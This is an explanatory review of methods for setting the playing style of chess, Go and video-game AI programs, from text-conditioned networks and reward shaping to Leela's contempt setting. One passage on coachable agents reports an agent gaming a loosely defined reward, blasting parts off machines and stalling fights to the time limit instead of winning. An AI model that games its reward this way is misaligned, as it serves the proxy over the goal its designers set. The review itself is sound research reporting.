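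On unseen games, the copies matched their own grandmasters' moves 48.3 per cent of the time on average. The original model matched 46.3 per cent and the copies trained on other grandmasters 46.6 per cent, so training on the right player's games rather than another's added about 1.7 percentage points. Frisoni and colleagues report that the right copy always did better than the average of the others, but in their own figures it did very slightly worse for Vachier-Lagrave, who had the fewest games.

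Badanin found similarly small effects with a stronger network. He trained 14 copies, each on the games of one top player, and the share of matching moves changed by −0.5 to +3.2 percentage points. The copy trained on Hikaru Nakamura's games had the largest increase in matching moves but also lost the most strength, about 40 Elo points. Badanin concludes that most of the copies failed to learn a personal style.

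His main network can also take a player's name as an instruction. After supervised training, it matched 56.2 per cent of the moves of 99 top players when given the right name, 55.0 per cent with another top player's name, and 54.7 per cent with no name. The comparison with a wrong name, a control that Omi and colleagues' average lacks, shows that most of this small gain depends on the player. The right name also made the player's moves more probable overall for 94 of the 99 players. The effect is therefore quite consistent across players, but it changes only about one move in a hundred, which an opponent would hardly notice.

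### Choosing between masters during a game

Frisoni and colleagues then combined five of their ten copies into a single model, Mixture of Masters. They averaged some of the weights and kept the rest separate. At each layer, small networks called routers score every copy based on the game so far, and the model uses the two copies with the highest scores. The routers learn only from predicting moves, without labels for which grandmaster suits which position.

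Against Stockfish's lowest skill level, the mixture scored about 69 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for the best single copy and 54 per cent for the original model. These scores partly reflect knowledge of the rules, because one illegal move loses the game and the copies got through only about 78 to 87 per cent of games without one. When the team restricted the five copies to legal moves, their scores rose by 11 to 15 points.

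The team tested whether it matters that each copy learned from one player by building control mixtures from the same grandmaster games divided at random. In the real mixture, the top two copies received at least 60 per cent of the total share in 84 per cent of cases, compared with less than 1 per cent in the control mixtures. The real mixture also played better. The copies evidently differed in ways that were useful to the routers, but not necessarily in style.

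Frisoni and colleagues illustrate a change of style with a game in which copies they associate with attacking play dominated before the model castled queenside, and copies they consider more tactical dominated before it made a sacrifice. Their survey gives such labels little support. The five copies came from Carlsen, Giri, Nakamura, Nepomniachtchi and So, and respondents largely agreed on a dominant style only for Nakamura. A better test would be to make the routers use one copy in the same positions and measure whether the model attacks more.

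### Thirty million descriptions

CHSM8 lets a user describe a style directly, for example by asking for solid, safe chess. Badanin built it in four stages:

1. A network with 210 million parameters learned to predict moves from 1.07 billion Lichess games. Both players in each game had a rating of at least 1800.
2. Language models described how one player had played in each of 30 million game sides. (A side is one player's part of a game.) Every described player had a rating of at least 2200.
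3. The network learned to predict the described player's moves while reading the description.
4. Preference training made its choice of moves depend more strongly on the description.

The finished network plays without search. Badanin measures its strength against a version of Stockfish limited to a nominal rating of 2000, so his ratings aren't comparable with human or Lichess ratings. After the first stage, the network was rated 1837 on this scale.

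The descriptions had to fit the games. The language model received the moves and a card of facts computed from the board, such as the number of sacrifices, the pressure on the enemy king and whether the queens were exchanged, but not the players' names or the result. It wrote five descriptions of different lengths, phrased as instructions a user might type. Another language model, given the moves but no card, could match a description to the right game among four only 29 per cent of the time, barely above the 25 per cent expected by chance. Given both, it succeeded 74 per cent of the time.

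A large model, Gemma-4-31B, described 3 million sides but was too slow to describe all 30 million. Badanin therefore trained a much smaller model on the 2.4 million sets of descriptions in which an automatic check found no contradiction with the card. The small model contradicted the card in 0.5 per cent of its descriptions, and the large one in 4.7 per cent. The check covers only five kinds of claim, such as a sacrifice that never happened, so other errors can remain.

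Another large model wrote vivid descriptions, but it described nearly every game as involving attacks, pawn pushes, trades and sacrifices. A description that fits every game can't teach a network to play differently. About 16 per cent of the model's descriptions also contradicted the card. In Badanin's tests, they carried a quarter to a fifth as much information about the moves as Gemma's did.

### Learning to use the description

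In the third stage, a separate text network turns each part of the description into a list of numbers, c. The top six of the chess network's 12 layers read these lists through an attention step:

x′ = x + tanh(g) × attention(x, c)

Here x is the layer's activations, and g is a number that training adjusts. g starts at 0, so the description has no effect at first and the network plays as before. Training then raises the probability of the moves that the described player made.

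In an earlier version, Badanin compressed the description into a single list, so the network couldn't select the part relevant to the current position. When he told that version to castle queenside and storm the enemy king with its pawns, 39 per cent of its castling moves were queenside. The later version reached 98 per cent halfway through training. Other parts of the training had also changed, but a controlled comparison confirmed that keeping the parts of the description separate made the network use the text much more.

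A network trained to copy games may still pay too little attention to the description, because it can predict many moves from the position alone. The fourth stage uses direct preference optimisation, a method that normally trains a model to prefer one answer over another. Badanin instead keeps the moves the same and changes the text. For a game y, the preferred case is the game with its own description, c⁺, and the rejected case is the same game with the description of another game, c⁻. The main part of the loss is

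loss = −log σ(β × [Δ(c⁺) − Δ(c⁻)])

Δ(c) = log π(y | c) − log π₀(y | c)

π is the probability that the network being trained gives to the described player's moves, and π₀ is the probability from a fixed copy made before this stage. σ is the logistic function, and β is 0.5. At the start, both values of Δ are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training raises Δ(c⁺) to 1 and lowers Δ(c⁻) to −3, the loss falls to 0.13.

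The loss is also 0.13 if Δ(c⁺) is −1 and Δ(c⁻) is −5. In that case, the network has become worse at predicting the game even with the right description. Badanin saw this happen in early runs, which lost 50 to 145 Elo points. He therefore added a term that rewards predicting the real moves under the right description and another that penalises large changes from the fixed copy.

The final network predicted moves slightly worse than before when given the right description, and much worse when given a wrong one. Preference training therefore mainly taught the network which moves don't fit a description. This training needed only about half a million game sides and 20 minutes on one chip.

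### How far the play changes

Badanin tested three simple instructions in 2,000 games each against the limited Stockfish:

| Instruction | What he measured | No instruction | After supervised training | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade queens as early as possible | Games with queens traded by move 20 | 21–23% | 53.0% | 66.5% |
| Push pawns aggressively and grab space | Pawn moves among the network's own moves | 25% | 29.0% | 31.9% |
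| Castle queenside and storm the king with pawns | Queenside share of castling moves | 13–14% | 97.3% | 99.7% |

Supervised training lowered the network's rating without an instruction by about 45 points, to 1792. After preference training, the rating was 1797. Both ratings have a margin of about 21 points. Preference training made the network better at following instructions without measurably weakening its ordinary play.

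The exact gains from preference training are less certain than they appear in the table, because Badanin chose this version from about 70 using the same few instructions. When he repeated the training with a different random start, 64.8 per cent of games had an early queen trade, still well above the 53 per cent from supervised training, so the improvement doesn't depend on one lucky run. The network also didn't trade queens or push pawns more when it received unrelated descriptions, so the effect comes from the content of the instruction.

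These instructions name actions that are easy to count. Following them shows that the network connects words with moves, but not that it chooses well between nearly equal moves. It may castle queenside in some positions where castling kingside is clearly better. Under the castling instruction, the rating fell to 1761 after supervised training and to 1717 after preference training.

Badanin calls *UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) the closest work to his own. Both use text to steer a chess network that imitates people, but UniMaia keeps an existing Leela-based policy network fixed and adds a module that reads the instructions. These instructions come largely from templates filled with information about the game, and they control aspects such as the opening and the playing strength. By contrast, telling CHSM8 to play like a player rated 800 hardly affects its strength, since none of the descriptions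 it learned from described a weak player.

Keeping the network fixed protects its original strength, but Badanin found that this made his own network much worse at following descriptions. Template labels are easy to produce and accurate, but when he included them in an early version, the network adapted too closely to their wording. He didn't play CHSM8 against UniMaia or give both the same instructions, so there is no direct comparison of how well they follow a style.

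### "Attack at all costs"

The instruction that comes closest to aggressiveness is also the hardest to evaluate. Badanin told CHSM8 to "attack the king at all costs and sacrifice material for the initiative":

| | Supervised, no instruction | Supervised, told to attack | Preference-trained, no instruction | Preference-trained, told to attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 1792 | 1752 | 1797 | 1647 |
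| Average loss per move, in centipawns | 217 | 242 | 217 | 280 |
| Checks per move | 0.067 | 0.076 | 0.068 | 0.075 |
| Captures per move | 0.222 | 0.227 | 0.221 | 0.226 |
| Queens traded by move 20 | 21% | 14% | 23% | 8% |

The preference-trained network loses 150 rating points when told to attack, a difference Badanin calls the attack gap. He explains that a network that follows the instruction literally gives up material without a plan and then loses to an accurate engine. A large gap may therefore mean that the network is following the instruction, but he acknowledges that faithful attacking play can't be told apart from bad play by the gap alone.

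The other measures only weakly support the idea that the network attacks more. It keeps the queens on the board, which fits the instruction, and it gives slightly more checks. But the preference-trained network gives no more checks than the supervised one, even though the instruction lowers its rating by over 100 points more. Preference training did increase checks further when the opponent was a network that plays more like a person. Badanin doesn't report how many sacrifices the network made or how many were sound.

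Average centipawn loss doesn't settle the question either. An equally skilled network may still lose more centipawns per move in sharp positions, because mistakes there are more serious. The supervised network's average loss fell from 217 to 196 centipawns when it was told to trade queens, perhaps because positions without queens are easier to play.

A better measure would separate good attacks from bad ones. Suppose we test three versions of a program on 200 positions. In half of them, an attacking move is as good as the best quiet move. In the other half, the attacking move loses 200 centipawns.

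| Version | Attacks when sound | Attacks when unsound | Total attacks | Average loss per position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 40 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 45 | 5 centipawns |
| Version A, told to attack | 80 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 85 | 5 centipawns |
| Version B, told to attack | 40 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 85 | 45 centipawns |

Both instructed versions attack 85 times, but only A has become more aggressive without becoming weaker. B has only added unsound attacks and has lost strength. If we measured how faithfully each version follows the instruction by how much strength it loses, B would seem more faithful than A.

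This affects which networks a researcher selects. Badanin used five measures to choose between versions of CHSM8, and one of them counted a larger attack gap as better. His selection therefore partly rewarded versions for playing worse when told to attack. He avoided some of that loss by limiting preference training to the moves that depended most on the description. The network then lost about 50 fewer points under the attack instruction and followed the other instructions equally well.

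### Attack, or the conditions in which attack worked

A description of a finished game reflects everything that happened in it, including the opponent's mistakes. A player who sacrifices a knight and wins with an attack will probably be described as an attacker. If the opponent defends well, the same sacrifice may lead to a long, losing endgame and a very different description. Hiding the result from the language model helps only a little, because the model can often infer how the game went from the moves and the facts on the card.

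The choice of games may add to this problem. Every described player had a rating of at least 2200, but opponents needed only 1800. In Badanin's published example, a player rated 2277 gives up a pawn for a fast attack and beats an opponent rated 1891 in 25 moves. The stronger player should score about 90 per cent in such a pairing under the Elo formula, whatever the style. A network trained on this example may learn that the attack is good, or only that strong players can still win with it against weaker ones.

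Badanin notes that players won 53.8 per cent of the training games with sacrifices, so these games weren't lost more often. But he doesn't give their win rate in games without sacrifices. The figure would be encouraging if they won 50 per cent of those games, but discouraging if they won 60 per cent.

Even so, copying attacking games shouldn't by itself make a network sacrifice everywhere. For a position s, a move m and a description c, Bayes' rule gives

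P(m | s, c) ∝ P(m | s) × P(c | s, m)

The first factor is how often players choose the move in that position. The second is how often games with that move receive the description. If 90 per cent of games with a sacrifice receive an attacking description, compared with 10 per cent of games with a quiet move, the description multiplies the odds of a sacrifice by nine. Where strong players sacrifice 20 per cent of the time, the probability rises to 69 per cent. Where the sacrifice is unsound and they play it only 0.5 per cent of the time, it rises to 4 per cent. A perfect imitator that plays its most probable move would therefore sacrifice in the first position but not in the second.

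This changes if something exaggerates the effect of the description. If we raise the second factor to the power w, the odds increase by 9ʷ:

| Position | No description | w = 1 | w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice often sound | 20% | 69% | 99% |
| Sacrifice almost never sound | 0.5% | 4% | 79% |

With w = 3, the program sacrifices in both positions. The description has overruled what the games taught it about when a sacrifice works.

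Badanin similarly exaggerated the effect of the description when the supervised network chose its moves. The attack gap was 209 points at a strength of 1.5 and 417 at a strength of 3. Preference training also strengthens the description's effect, which may be why the gap grew from 40 to 150 points. On this account, the network had learned some of the conditions for a good attack from the games, and the later training weakened their influence. The small gap after supervised training fits this explanation, but it doesn't rule out that the network had just followed the description less closely.

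Several experiments could separate these possibilities. A researcher could balance the attacking and quiet games by result and by the difference in rating, then repeat the training. Descriptions based only on the moves up to a certain point would keep the opponent's later mistakes out of the instruction. The researcher could also compare results against Stockfish with results against a network that imitates people. If the attack gap is much smaller against the human-like network, the attacks may depend on mistakes that people make under pressure. If it is equally large, the attacks are probably bad against people too.

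### What may not carry over to superhuman programs

None of the networks described here that follow a requested style is superhuman. CHSM8 scores below the limited Stockfish, Mixture of Masters can lose to Stockfish's lowest level, and the style vectors imitate ordinary online players. A superhuman program also reaches positions that such players rarely see, and labels from their games may be unreliable there.

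Search is the larger difference. Suppose an AlphaZero-type program used a policy network that follows descriptions, and an instruction to attack raised a sacrifice's policy probability to 0.70 and left a quiet move at 0.30. If the search values the two moves equally, the program plays the sacrifice because of its higher policy probability. If the sacrifice's value is 0.2 lower on the scale from −1 to 1, it gets only about 135 of 800 visits with c = 1.5, and the program plays the quiet move.

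The largest disadvantage that the instruction can overcome follows from the search rule. With fixed values, the two moves get equal numbers of visits when their values differ by approximately

2c × (P₁ − P₂) / √N

where P₁ and P₂ are their policy probabilities and N is the total number of visits. For 800 visits, this is 2 × 1.5 × 0.40 / 28.3 ≈ 0.04, or about 2 percentage points of expected score. For 80,000 visits, it is 0.004. A longer search thus removes the unsound sacrifices that hurt CHSM8, but keeps the preference for attack when two moves are almost exactly equal.

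This would suit a user who wants a strong program with an attacking style, as long as the value network evaluates the attacks correctly. The instruction should apply only to the program's own moves. If the policy also applied it to the opponent's moves, the search would spend too much time on counterattacks and too little on the best defence.

Badanin suggests adding text instructions to stronger networks and using a little search so that risky styles weaken play less. The calculation suggests that a deeper search would also make the style harder to notice, because fewer moves would be close enough in value for the instruction to affect the choice. To make a superhuman program accept a slightly worse position for an attack, one would have to change the values that the search compares as well as the policy's training games.

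## Setting style by rewards, opponents and the value of a draw

An AlphaZero-type program learns its values from a single reward, the result of the game. A researcher can change these values by adding a second reward, such as one for attacking. This is called reward shaping, and whether it has a lasting effect on style depends on the form of the extra reward.

### When an extra reward changes nothing

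Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved the basic result in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). Let the potential Φ(s) be any number that depends only on the position s, such as how close White's pieces stand to Black's king. For each step from s to the next position s′, the program receives the extra reward

F = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count less (γ = 1 means no discount). An extra reward of this form never changes which policy is best. With γ = 1, the extra rewards over a game add up to Φ(end) − Φ(start), because everything in between cancels. If Φ is 0 in every final position, the total is −Φ(start), however the program played.

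In an invented example, White has a position with a potential of 0.2 and can either attack, which raises the potential to 0.6, or make a quiet move, which leaves it unchanged. The last two columns show a different reward of 0.1 for every check, assuming the attack leads to three checks.

| | Expected result | Potential-based reward | Total | Reward for checks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0.10 | 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 | −0.10 | 0.3 | 0.40 |
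| Quiet move | 0.30 | 0 − 0.2 = −0.2 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.30 |

With the potential-based reward, the program gets 0.4 for starting the attack but loses it again by the end of the game, so the quiet move stays ahead by 0.2. The reward for checks makes the attack the better choice. Ng, Harada and Russell also showed that any extra reward that isn't potential-based changes the best policy in at least some tasks.

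Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko extended the result to several learning agents in 2011. In a two-player game, the extra reward shifts a player's total by a constant, so it doesn't change the player's best reply to any opposing strategy. It therefore doesn't change the Nash equilibria, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Shaping can still influence which equilibrium the players learn. It might leave a program with a different habit among equally good moves, but it isn't a reliable way to produce a particular habit.

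A dependable change of style needs a reward that changes which moves are best, at least among moves of almost equal value. The size of the reward limits how much playing strength is lost. If the style rewards in a whole game always add up to between 0 and 0.02, the best policy under the new reward gives up at most 0.02 in expected result against a given opponent. When results are scored from −1 to 1, that is one percentage point of expected score.

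### Aggressive and defensive fighters

Oh, Rho and colleagues (2019), in *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used rewards of this second kind in the duels of *Blade & Soul*, a commercial online game. Two players have three minutes to reduce each other's health to zero. The agents use a neural network without search and act ten times a second. An agent gains 10 points for a win and loses 10 for a defeat. It also receives the change in its health lead over its opponent, with health measured on a scale from 0 to 10.

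The team trained three agents with different extra terms:

| | Aggressive | Balanced | Defensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty per time step | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0 |
| Weight of own health to opponent's health | 5:5 | 5:5 | 6:4 |
| Penalty for distance from the opponent | 0.002 | 0.0002 | 0 |
| Average length of a fight | 66.6 s | 91.7 s | 179.9 s |
| Wins against an agent without style rewards | 59.5% | 63.8% | 63.2% |
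| Wins against professionals | 11 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 5 of 10 |

None of these reward terms cancels out over a fight. Before discounting, an extra minute reduces the aggressive agent's total reward by 4.8 points, nearly half the reward for a win. The health term resembles a potential-based reward, but it doesn't subtract the agent's final health lead at the end of the fight, so the agent learns to value the margin.

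Oh and colleagues report only one measure of style, the average length of a fight. The rewards strongly affected it, but the penalty directly targets time, so fight length reveals little about how the agents fought. The defensive agent's average is almost exactly the three-minute limit, which means that nearly all its fights lasted until time ran out.

Against the agent without style rewards, the aggressive agent did slightly worse than the other two, with each figure based on 1,000 fights. Against five professionals it did far better, even though the team delayed the agents' actions by 230 milliseconds to match human reaction times. If style made no difference, a result this lopsided would occur about once in a hundred times. The comparison is imperfect because the professionals chose how many games to play against each agent in the preliminary tests. In interviews, the professionals explained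 that people need short breaks during a fight and that the aggressive agent never allowed them any. The value of an aggressive style therefore seems to depend on the opponent.

### One agent with adjustable styles

The fighting-game team had to train a separate agent for each style. Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues (2026), in *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay*, train a single agent whose style the user can set afterwards. Its reward is

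r = r_task + Σ θᵢ × rᵢ

where r_task rewards success at the game, rᵢ rewards style i, and the weight θᵢ sets how much that style matters. The agent receives the weights as part of its input. During training they change from one episode to the next, so the agent learns what to do under many different settings.

The main tests used *Horizon Forbidden West*, an adventure game in which the heroine fights animal-like machines. The agent had 18 style weights, including ones for close combat, traps and particular weapons. In most episodes, only one weight was nonzero. The team also reused each recorded step by calculating its style reward under four other randomly drawn sets of weights. Without this reuse, the agent won less often and followed the requested style less well.

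For most styles, the style score is the share of its damage that the agent inflicts in the requested way. For styles that involve removing parts of a machine, the score is the share of those parts removed. The team ran 57,000 fights against 19 kinds of machine. The agent won 99.8 per cent of its fights with no style request, and still won 97 per cent when told to avoid its favourite weapon.

For five styles on which the agent had done comparatively badly, the team also trained specialists that learned only that style:

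| Style | Style score, adjustable agent | Style score, specialist | Win rate, adjustable agent | Win rate, specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close combat | 0.90 | 0.92 | 83% | 86% |
| Traps | 0.98 | 0.99 | 92% | 95% |
| Bolt weapon | 1.00 | 1.00 | 88% | 91% |
| Electric shock | 0.41 | 0.56 | 99% | 71% |
| Removing canisters | 0.37 | 0.34 | 96% | 65% |

The specialists were slightly better at the first three. For electric shock, the specialist followed the style more closely but lost far more fights, so the two agents mainly differed in how they balanced style against winning. The specialist was worse on both measures only for canisters. Capobianco and colleagues suggest that practising other styles helps the agent explore and gives it better internal representations. They also found that training each style over a range of weights worked better than always training it at the weight used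 in the test, which fits this explanation.

Users can choose how much strength to give up. According to the paper, the win rate for close combat falls from nearly 100 to 40 per cent as the weight rises. This is hard to reconcile with the table, where the agent won 83 per cent at about 95 per cent of the maximum weight, unless the 40 per cent comes from harder fights. The agent also responds quickly when the request changes during a fight, taking an average of 3.5 steps, or 0.7 seconds, after a switch from one weapon to another.

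Some styles had side effects. The agent got the same reward for removing a machine's parts whether they came off intact or in pieces, so it learned to blow several off at once with explosives. Against the three weakest machines, 85 of 3,420 fights ran to the time limit. According to the team, removing parts earned much more reward than winning, so the agent kept chasing the machine in search of the perfect shot.

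In the racing game *Gran Turismo 7*, the team adjusted the agent's aggressiveness by penalising it for coming closer to another car than a set distance, up to 2 metres lengthwise and 1 metre sideways. When the sideways distance is set low, the agent overtakes more, defends its position harder and wins more races, but it also collides more often, which the win rate alone would not show.

None of these agents uses search. In an AlphaZero-type program, the value network could take style weights as an input in the same way and predict the result plus the style rewards. The search would then compare values that include the user's preference. None of the studies described here tried this in chess.

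### Choosing the opponents

A program's best style also depends on whom it trains against. Oh and colleagues trained the three fighting agents against one another and earlier versions of themselves, then compared them with agents trained only against earlier versions of their own style. They tested both groups on opponents that neither had met. Training against the mix of opponents raised the defensive agent's win rate from 56.5 to 75.3 per cent and the balanced agent's from 72.1 to 79.6 per cent, but the aggressive agent's stayed at about 65 per cent. The team argues that constant attacks force any opponent to fight back, so the aggressive agent has much the same experience against everyone.

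Song, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tried to shape the style of simulated eleven-player football teams in *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios*. When they rewarded passes, the players passed more, but most of the passes were unnecessary and often lost the ball. Penalties for losing the ball then discouraged passing altogether, and finding the right balance took too much computation.

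Choosing a suitable opponent worked better. The team first used rewards to produce a side that pressed hard, partly by penalising each player's distance from the nearest opponent. Another side, trained against it, learned to pass well because players who keep the ball too long under pressure lose it. Song and colleagues say that simple rewards for goals scored and conceded can be enough for a side to learn this.

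Training against the wrong opponent can also produce a style that nobody wants. The game's built-in bot often runs into offside positions, so teams trained against it learned to push every player forward, win the ball back and charge at the goal. Adding a reward for pressing didn't change this as long as the bot remained among the opponents. One version began to defend and lost to the bot, so the next stopped defending and beat it again. When the researchers replaced the bot with teams trained with other rewards, more varied styles developed.

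This evidence is weaker than that from the fighting game, because Song and colleagues give no figures for the useless passes or for the improvement from changing opponents. They also chose the passing side's starting network carefully, which may explain part of the improvement. A style learned against a pressing opponent may also work less well against others.

### A team of AlphaZero players

In *Diversifying AI* (2023), Tom Zahavy and colleagues at DeepMind extended AlphaZero to a team of chess players. They trained one network to represent the team, with an extra input that selects the player. The players learned both to win and to play differently from one another.

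As a group, they solved twice as many difficult puzzles as an ordinary AlphaZero. The varied team also did better than a more uniform one, so the gain can't come only from a team having more attempts than a single player. Different players were best in different openings, and choosing a player for each opening gained about 50 Elo over AlphaZero.

This is the best evidence here that a superhuman program can vary its play without becoming weaker, at least when something selects the right player for each position. But the method rewards any kind of difference between players, so a user can choose among the styles that emerge but can't request an attacking player in advance, and the team may not include one.

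### Points or wins in Go

Changing the main reward is more drastic than adding a small one. AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning and ignored the margin in points. In *Leela Zero Score*, Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022) trained a similar program on the small 9×9 board with the difference in points as its reward. They divided this difference by 81, the number of intersections on the board, to keep it between −1 and 1.

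Rewarding points instead of wins changes which risks are worth taking. Suppose a program can settle for a certain win by 1.5 points or start a fight that it wins by 15 points 60 per cent of the time and loses by 10 points otherwise. The fight is worth 0.6 × 15 − 0.4 × 10 = 5 points on average. A program trained for points starts the fight despite the 40 per cent chance of losing, while one trained for wins takes the certain win.

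The program's games against Carlo Metta, a strong amateur and one of the paper's co-authors, were much like this. It lost 14 games and won one, although it had a clear advantage several times. Pasqualini and colleagues describe its style as direct and aggressive. In balanced positions where a narrow win was available, it repeatedly tried to increase its margin and lost as a result. It also seemed unwilling to give up a few stones for a better overall result.

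It was about 1,500 Elo weaker than SAI, a program trained in nearly the same way on wins and losses. By the Elo formula, it would win about one game in 5,600 against SAI. Neither more training nor a larger network helped.

Pasqualini and colleagues write only that one may argue that the reckless play was a direct effect of training for points. A weak program may also attack unwisely because it misjudges the attack. One could separate these explanations by checking whether the program's gambles gained points on average, as they should if it was pursuing its reward well. The study compares a single training run of each kind, and its only evidence on style is one player's reading of 15 games.

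The strongest Go programs use the score more carefully. KataGo adds to the chance of winning a score term that levels off for large leads, so the program gains little by risking a win for more points. SAI can estimate the score but still learns from wins and losses.

### What a draw is worth

Chess has no margin of victory, but it does have draws, and their value affects how much risk a program takes. Since 2019, Leela's value network has predicted separate chances of a win (W), a draw (D) and a loss (L). The search can then use the value

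W − L + q × D

where q is the value of a draw for the program. Normally q is 0. The release notes in Leela Chess Zero's *LeelaChessZero/lc0 v0.30.0-rc2* describe a setting that changes it from White's point of view. At −1, a draw counts as a loss for White, as in an "Armageddon" game, in which Black needs only a draw to win the match.

In another invented example, White has a quiet move and a sharp one:

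| | Win | Draw | Loss | Value with q = 0 | Value with q = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet move | 15% | 75% | 10% | 0.05 | −0.70 |
| Sharp move | 30% | 42% | 28% | 0.02 | −0.40 |

With normal scoring, the quiet move is better. The sharp move becomes better when a draw is worth less than about −0.09, so even a small penalty for draws can change a program's style when two moves are close in value. The program then loses more games in exchange for fewer draws, whoever its opponent is.

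### How an assumed rating gap sharpens play

Leela also has a setting called contempt, introduced in version 0.30, which assumes that the opponent is weaker. *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (Leela Chess Zero, 2023) presents it as part of an effort to make the predicted chances more realistic. The user enters a rating and a rating gap, and the program converts the value network's win, draw and loss chances into those expected between players with those ratings.

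The conversion describes a position with two numbers, White's advantage μ and the uncertainty of the result s:

W = σ((μ − 1) / s) and L = σ((−μ − 1) / s)

Here σ is the logistic function, and the remaining probability is the chance of a draw. An advantage of μ = 1 gives White a 50 per cent chance of winning, which is also how Leela now displays its evaluations. Contempt then replaces μ with

μ′ = μ + s² × d

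where d grows with the assumed rating gap. (The rating that the user enters also changes s, because weaker players make more mistakes and draw less. The example below leaves s unchanged.) Because the shift depends on s², contempt adds much more to an uncertain position than to a quiet one. With d = 0.3, the two moves from the last example change as follows:

| | Win | Draw | Loss | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
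| Quiet move, no contempt | 15% | 75% | 10% | 0.05 |
| Quiet move, with contempt | 17% | 74% | 9% | 0.08 |
| Sharp move, no contempt | 30% | 42% | 28% | 0.02 |
| Sharp move, with contempt | 37% | 41% | 22% | 0.16 |

The sharp move is now clearly better, because a stronger player can do little with a nearly certain draw, while a complicated position gives a weaker opponent many chances to go wrong. With contempt, unlike with a lower value for draws, the program still maximises its expected score, but it assumes an opponent who makes more mistakes.

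Contempt takes effect during play and leaves the trained network unchanged, so the user can adjust it before every game. Leela Chess Zero's *Releases* describes it as a transformation of the value network's output. It doesn't change the policy network, so the search still examines the usual moves first, and the changed values need many visits to overcome the policy's preferences.

### What Sadler found

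Matthew Sadler, the grandmaster who co-wrote the 2019 work on AlphaZero's rook-pawn advances, tested contempt on openings. He writes in one post that contempt doesn't change Leela's evaluation and its effect develops only as Leela searches, so the search needs at least about 10,000 positions per move. His claim about the evaluation contradicts the release notes, but his advice to search that many positions fits a setting that changes the values and not the policy.

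In *Getting Leela to analyse and play in the style you want!*, Sadler (2024) imagines an opponent 400 points weaker than Leela's side, which is rated at about 2700. He used Leela to find ideas for White in the Slav Defence, a solid opening. After a long analysis, it suggested pushing the g-pawn on move 5, where Black can simply take it. When Stockfish and the engine Komodo played the positions out without contempt, the results were mixed and the games tended to return to equality.

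Sadler then played three games as Black against Leela with the same setting. He took the pawn each time and lost in 23, 22 and 27 moves. Engines normally try to equalise in an objectively dubious line, and Sadler was impressed that Leela instead kept the tension high, sometimes with quiet preparatory moves, until he made a mistake.

The losses are weak evidence of how well contempt works, since Leela would probably have beaten him without it too. In the third game, he also avoided the move he suspected was best, partly because he wanted an exciting game for his audience. His account is better evidence of a change in style, though it includes no count of sacrifices and no comparison games without contempt.

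His settings also show how easily a user can misjudge the effect's strength. He entered a second setting that halved the contempt, but a bug doubled it again at ratings below 2800, so he ended up with the 400 he intended. A Leela developer told him that 400 was already extreme. Leela Chess Zero's *GM Matthew Sadler on WDL contempt* (2024) announced corrections for the next version, including a fix for a bug that weakened contempt in networks with a high draw rate.

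Sadler also questions the assumption behind contempt that wild tactics are always the best way to play against a weaker opponent. Some weaker players are good at tactics and poor at endings, and the program can't infer from a rating gap what kind of mistakes an opponent makes.

### Playing without a knight

Odds games, in which the stronger side starts without a piece, are a natural use for contempt. A program that is a knight down would probably lose to perfect play whatever it did, so it has to look for positions where its opponent may go wrong. In March 2024, Leela Chess Zero played a ten-game match against the Czech grandmaster David Navara. It had White in every game and started alternately without its queen's knight and its king's knight. The initial time limit was five minutes per player plus three seconds per move.

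Navara prepared by playing through more than 250 games. Sadler reports that Navara tried to follow five principles in every game: keep the king safe, exchange queens when possible, keep the position simple and quiet, avoid creating weaknesses and watch the clock. Most of these help avoid the complicated positions that contempt steers an engine toward. Sadler says a good start gave Navara the confidence to carry on in the same way.

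The bots have since become stronger. A forum announcement from around the end of 2024, *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*, claims that no one had yet managed an even score against the knight-odds bot at any time limit. An anonymous grandmaster had come closest, with 4.5 points to 5.5. If Navara's match went as well as Sadler's report suggests, the claim must concern later versions.

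By 6 December 2025, the odds bots had played over a million games, about 70 per cent of them without a queen. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that Leela was beating grandmasters by significant margins in rapid games when it played without a rook. When it played blitz without a queen, a person needed to be close to International Master level to break even. In March 2026, Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) described a public challenge in which Leela gave up its queen for one of the opponent's knights. The challenge offered $300 to the first titled player with a Lichess blitz rating above 2500 to win a series of 30 consecutive games. By the time of the post, it had finished and another was beginning, in which Leela starts without both knights.

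These results show that a superhuman program can very successfully play for its opponents' mistakes. It is unclear how much contempt contributes, because the networks and the search have also improved. Measuring its contribution would require the same bot to play people of similar strength with contempt on and off.

### The price of each method

The experiments measured strength in different games and against different opponents, so only rough comparisons are possible:

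| Method | Strength lost | Side effects | Can the style change after training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate agents with style rewards (fighting game) | Little against another agent; the aggressive style did best against people | The defensive agent plays for time | No |
| Style weights as an input (adventure game) | From almost nothing to about 17 percentage points of win rate for the main styles tested | The agent exploits loosely defined rewards | Yes, even during a fight |
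| Choice of opponents (football) | Not measured | The style may depend on the opponent's habits or flaws | No |
| Varied team (AlphaZero) | None; a gain of about 50 Elo with the right player for each opening | Nobody chooses the styles in advance | Only by switching players |
| Points as the reward (9×9 Go) | About 1,500 Elo | The program risks won games for a larger margin | No |
| Contempt (Leela) | Not measured | Dubious moves if the opponent is stronger than assumed | Yes, before every game |

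Contempt is the most practical of these methods for a user who wants a superhuman chess program to attack more. It needs no training and, unlike a change to the policy alone, keeps its effect in a longer search. But contempt favors uncertain results in general, so it would favor an uncertain endgame as much as an attack on the king. Style weights could target attacks on the king directly, if someone can define a reward for such attacks that the program can't earn in some easier way.

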